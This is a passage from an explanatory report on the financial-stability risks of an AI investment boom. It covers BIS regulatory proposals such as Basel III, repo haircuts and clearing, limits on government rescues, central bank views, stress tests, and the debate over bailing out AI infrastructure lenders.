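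Central banks could help too. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) finds that lower interest rates can turn an AI slump into a boom, but that AI makes the choice between inflation and employment harder in the short run. Rate cuts also stop working as rates approach zero. If r-star fell to −3% and people expected inflation of 2%, the neutral nominal interest rate would be −1%, which would be hard for a central bank to achieve because people can hold cash instead.

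A lasting bottleneck would therefore need several things to go wrong at once. The economist Alex Imas, who worked through similar models in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, thinks the conditions for shrinking output are probably too extreme to occur, but that job losses could hold AI-driven growth to the lower end of current forecasts. The BIS's scenario also involves slow growth, not a shrinking economy.

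There is little sign of a bottleneck so far. Aldasoro and colleagues report that US employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in industries with high AI exposure than in those with low exposure between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025. Such a small difference could have causes other than AI, and US consumer spending has kept growing.

### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

Growth could also disappoint because some work still needs people. The BIS cites Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who argue that the slowest task, or weakest link, can hold back everything else. In the simplest case, if AI makes a share a of the work k times faster, the whole job becomes

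1/(1 − a + a/k)

times faster. If AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster, the job speeds up only 4.8 times. Even infinitely fast AI could not get beyond five times, because people still have to do the remaining fifth.

This limit depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI learned to do 99% of it, the maximum would rise from five times to 100 times. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite such limits if automation advances fast enough.

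Weak links also make a demand bottleneck less likely. If every product still needs some human work, the people who can do that work become scarce and their pay tends to rise. The need for human work slows growth, but workers keep more of the income and go on spending it. They would lose this protection only if so many people could do the remaining jobs that wages stayed low.

### What central bankers have said since June

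Days after the BIS published its report, central bankers at the European Central Bank's annual conference discussed the risks of AI being either very successful or disappointing. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) describes the fear that very successful AI could put so many people out of work that the economy fell into recession, which would undermine the case for the investment. Disappointing AI would also fail to repay investors. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, pointed out that there was a dotcom bubble even though the internet turned out better than anyone had imagined.

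Warsh, long an optimist about AI, has argued that it could let the US economy grow faster without more inflation, which might allow the Fed to cut rates. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, objects that this is a bet on the long run, while AI is clearly adding to inflation now.

Warsh's tone changed in the autumn. On 16 October he linked the surge in AI investment to inflation pressure (Almazora, *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*, 2026). He also said the path to AI's benefits might be "very bumpy" (ABC News, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy*, 2026). A month later he warned that AI investments could disappoint, share prices fall and unemployment rise, and said Fed staff had begun to study different scenarios. He did not mention inflation that day, although many of his colleagues had just signalled support for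 further rate rises.

Even if Warsh is right about productivity, he could be wrong to expect lower interest rates. Faster productivity growth might bring inflation down for a few years and let the Fed cut rates. But if Jefferson is right, the same growth would raise r-star, and the Fed would eventually need a higher rate to keep inflation at 2%.

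## What regulators and governments could do

The BIS's proposals for financial regulators would limit the damage an AI bust does to lenders and markets. They would not limit AI spending itself, and they would barely affect a company like Microsoft, which still pays for its investments with its own cash. Regulators developed most of these ideas after the 2008 crisis and the panic of March 2020, before AI debt was a concern.

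### What the BIS proposes

The BIS first wants countries to finish introducing Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. One of the last parts limits how far banks can use their own risk models to reduce the capital they need. Suppose a bank's loans amount to $100 billion of risk under a standard formula, but only $50 billion under the bank's own models. Under Basel III, the bank has to use at least $72.5 billion. If it needs capital worth 10% of that amount, it must have $7.25 billion instead of $5 billion. This would protect banks if neoclouds or private credit funds could not repay them, but it would not protect a pension fund that had made the same loans.

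Minimum haircuts would limit how much hedge funds can borrow. Hedge funds often borrow through repos, in which a fund sells a bond to a lender and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards. If the lender provides $98 million for bonds worth $100 million, the haircut is 2%. The table shows what happens to a fund that holds $100 million of bonds, borrows as much as it can and has no spare cash:

| Haircut | Fund's own money, $ million | Bonds it must sell if prices fall 1%, $ million |
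| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2 | 49 |
| 5% | 5 | 19 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |

With a 2% haircut, the 1% fall costs the fund half of its own money, so it can keep only about half of its bonds. Many lenders ask for no haircut. The BIS's *High public debt and shifting financial markets* (2026), the second chapter of the annual report, estimates that around 70% of the dollar repos that hedge funds arrange directly with lenders have no haircut, based on data from euro area institutions.

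Some market participants say that assessing repos individually is misleading, because lenders look at a fund's whole portfolio. A fund that owns a bond and has bet against a very similar one may face little risk. The BIS answers that lenders often cannot see all of a client's positions, and that prices that usually move together can diverge in a panic. But it opposes a uniform minimum haircut, because in many repos the haircut protects the party that provides the bond.

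Higher haircuts would make it less likely that a fall in AI shares or bonds forced hedge funds to sell other assets. The Financial Stability Board recommended minimums in 2015, including 6% for shares in major indexes, but left out government bonds.

Stricter liquidity rules would apply to open-ended funds, which let investors withdraw their money at short notice. Suppose investors take $10 million out of a $100 million bond fund, and selling the bonds quickly costs $300,000. If those who leave get the full $10 million, those who stay bear the cost, so everyone has a reason to leave first. A fund can prevent this by charging the cost to those who leave, or by making them wait for their money. Stricter rules would help most if many investors wanted to leave private credit funds open to retail investors, or funds that hold hyperscalers' bonds.

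With central clearing, a clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade. A bank that borrows $100 million in one repo and lends it to a hedge fund in another can often cancel the two against each other, which gives it room to trade more when others want to sell. The clearing house can also demand collateral from the largest hedge funds, which now get the best terms. Central clearing would help government bond markets keep working after an AI crash, but it would not help with data centre loans. A clearing house may also demand more collateral in a panic, which could force funds to sell, and its failure would be extremely dangerous. The United States has decided to require clearing for many government bond trades, but in 2025 it postponed the deadlines by a year.

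Finally, the BIS wants detailed reports on how much non-banks borrow, how they are connected to banks and what private credit funds have lent. With loan-by-loan data, a regulator could see that 20 funds and three banks had all lent to the same neocloud, and perhaps that two of those lenders had a claim on the same chips. This is probably the most useful of the proposals for AI finance, but it would reveal little about the rent and guarantees that hyperscalers and chip makers owe. For that, investors would need companies to disclose more in their accounts, such as the expected cost of guarantees, which Moody's has asked for. The Financial Accounting Standards Board sets accounting rules in the United States, and the BIS's proposals do not include changes to them.

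### Why a rescue could be harder than before

Governments usually borrow more in a recession, and a financial panic can make that expensive. The BIS illustrates this with a formula for the budget surplus, before interest payments, that keeps public debt stable relative to GDP:

C(b) = (r − g − γ)b + ab².

Here b is debt as a share of GDP, r is a basic interest rate and g is economic growth. The term γ is the discount a government gets when markets are calm, and the term a measures how quickly its interest rate rises with its debt.

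Suppose, using invented numbers, that r − g − γ is zero and a is 1% in calm markets. A government with debt of 100% of GDP then needs a surplus of 1% of GDP. If a panic reduces γ by one percentage point and doubles a, the required surplus rises to 3%. For a government with debt of 50% of GDP, it rises from 0.25% to 1%. Either government could let its debt grow for a while instead, but the one with high debt has more reason to fear that investors will object.

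Many governments start from a weak fiscal position. According to the BIS, advanced economies have run deficits averaging 1.9% of GDP since 2022, excluding interest payments and adjusted for the state of the economy, compared with 1.1% over the previous two decades.

Hedge funds could make such a panic worse. Many buy government bonds with borrowed money and sell futures on similar bonds, to profit from small differences in price. Their exposure to US government debt has more than doubled relative to GDP since 2022. If an AI crash frightened lenders into raising haircuts (the share of a bond's value they won't lend against) from 2% to 4%, a fund that had borrowed as much as it could would have to sell half its bonds, even if their price had not moved. Those sales would push up the government's borrowing costs just as it needed money for unemployment benefits.

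British pension funds had to sell government bonds in a similar way in 2022, after the government announced large unfunded tax cuts. The BIS cites estimates that forced sales pushed prices as much as 7% below their underlying value and caused roughly half of the fall that followed the announcement.

The BIS links very high public debt to a tenfold rise in the risk of severe US Treasury market stress, from about 0.3% to 3.8%. The data run only from 2011 to 2024, and debt rose over most of that period, so the model may partly reflect other things that changed in those years. US government bonds also gained value in two of this autumn's AI sell-offs.

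Central banks can stop a bond panic by buying bonds, but this normally stimulates the economy, which is a problem when inflation is high. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that some Fed policymakers had raised the possibility of a half-point rate increase in December. Hernández de Cos recommends following the example of the Bank of England, which in 2022 bought £19.3 billion of bonds in under three weeks and had sold all of them by the following January, while continuing to raise interest rates.

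The BIS suggests that central banks could also lend directly to non-banks, which many of them cannot do now. Loans end on a fixed date, so a central bank would not have to decide when to sell, as it does after buying bonds. But hedge funds might take more risks if they knew they could borrow from the central bank, so the BIS would limit these loans to funds that regulators supervise.

High public debt is a bigger obstacle to fighting a recession than to rescuing lenders. The BIS notes that governments usually get back some or all of the money they spend on bailouts after several years. Most of the cost of a financial crisis comes from lost output, lower tax revenue and extra spending. If the US government covered losses equal to half of all publicly traded AI debt, it would make a one-time payment of about 1.7% of GDP, but a long recession could cost it much more.

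### Objections to stricter rules

Stricter bank rules can shift lending to non-banks that the rules don't cover. Private credit grew partly because banks found some loans to riskier companies less attractive after 2008. The BIS proposes "congruent regulation", or similar rules for companies that pose similar risks, whatever their legal form. It admits that this is difficult. A hedge fund and an insurer can hold the same bond and be dangerous for different reasons, and many countries divide responsibility for them between several regulators.

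Tighter rules can also make useful projects more expensive, though for AI this effect would probably be small. Suppose a bank has to fund 15% of a data centre loan with shareholders' money instead of 10%. If shareholders want a return of 10% and the bank's other money costs 4%, the loan becomes 0.3 percentage points more expensive. Like higher interest rates, this barely changes what a data centre has to earn, so the rule would stop few AI projects, good or bad. A small company with thin profits might suffer more.

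Timing is a more serious problem. The Basel Committee agreed the last parts of Basel III in 2017, and in 2026 the BIS was still asking countries to finish introducing them. Rules take years to write, and AI-related debt is growing so quickly that they could arrive after the bust, or even make it worse. In the haircut example, if a new rule raised the haircut from 2% to 5%, a fund with $2 million of its own money would have to sell $60 million of its $100 million of bonds. Regulators would therefore need to phase in higher haircuts while markets are calm.

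### What authorities have done since June

The Bank of England is testing how private lending would hold up in a deep recession. Its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a voluntary exercise with 46 banks, insurers, pension funds and investment firms. They work out what they would do over five years in which British GDP falls 4%, share prices fall 35% and the Bank's interest rate reaches 7%. The Bank then tells them how the others reacted, and they can change their answers. Ordinary stress tests usually check whether each bank would survive on its own, so they can miss the damage if every lender pulls back at once.

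The Bank launched the exercise in December 2025, before the BIS's warning, and has already collected information from all 46 participants to fill gaps in its knowledge of private markets. It planned to publish interim findings later in 2026 and a final report in 2027.

AI is only a secondary factor in the scenario. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says AI valuations fall and AI development slows, but the recession starts with a geopolitical shock and shortages of technology hardware. This resembles the BIS's "supply side roadblock" more than its main fear, that customers will not pay enough. The Bank of England is considering turmoil caused by AI for its next exercise but has not decided.

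A separate AI stress test planned for 2027 concerns cyber attacks and disrupted services, not investment losses, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

All 32 large US banks passed the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, according to *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test* (Daly, 2026). The results, published a few days before the BIS's report, suggest that banks can absorb large losses, which came to $708 billion in the test. But Daly describes the scenario as a property crash, and the banks most exposed to AI may not be those most exposed to property.

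Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee kept an extra bank capital requirement of 2% on British lending. The committee can lower it in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses without cutting loans. But later that month the Bank completed a review that reduces capital requirements, which could allow £175 billion of extra lending, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026).

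The cut came in the same week as the Bank's warning about AI debt, and it fits badly with the BIS's advice to resist deregulation. The Bank of England says the change will support sustainable growth. That is a fair argument if banks use the freed capital to lend to ordinary businesses, but they could also pay it out to shareholders, which would leave them with less to absorb losses in a bust.

### Would taxpayers pay for an AI bust?

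The idea of a government guarantee for AI infrastructure became controversial in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a possible federal "backstop" for its financing. She soon said OpenAI was not seeking one, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

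A government guarantee would make borrowing cheaper because taxpayers would take some of the risk. Suppose a lender has an equal chance of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million on a data centre. It should refuse the loan, because it would lose $5 million on average. If it expects the government to cover half of any loss, it would gain $2.5 million on average, so it makes the loan. The same thing happens if lenders merely believe a rescue is likely, so a government can encourage bad loans without promising anything.

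The largest guarantee now under discussion is private. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the guarantee would support a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, and that Nvidia was also considering $350 billion of chip financing. Nvidia's shareholders would bear any losses first, but if a bust left the company owing that much, it could ask the government for help.

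Opposition to a bailout comes from both the left and the right. Horowitz (2026) makes a conservative case against one in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, warning that taxpayers could face another rescue in 2027. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse a bailout.

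Critics disagree about what counts as a bailout. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, published in The Nation, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) apply the word to a bill that they say is full of gifts to the AI industry. Faster permits can encourage companies to build too much, but they do not by themselves make taxpayers responsible for anyone's debts. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026) objects that public ownership of AI companies would concentrate power in Washington. It would also expose taxpayers to losses and give the government a reason to protect companies it partly owned.

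Some support exists already. Dayen (2026) points out in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that if bad AI loans brought down a life insurer, state guaranty funds would pay its policyholders. This protects retired people more than AI investors, and the limit is usually $250,000 for an annuity. Other insurers provide the money, but many states let them deduct some of it from their taxes, so taxpayers could bear part of the cost without a new vote in Congress.

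Governments can protect the rest of the economy without saving AI companies' shareholders. During a panic, central banks traditionally lend against good collateral and at a high interest rate, which helps only sound borrowers. If a government wanted to keep an AI lab running for national security reasons, it could finance the lab while it went through bankruptcy, as the United States did with General Motors in 2009. GM's old shareholders lost almost everything, and the government still lost about $11 billion.
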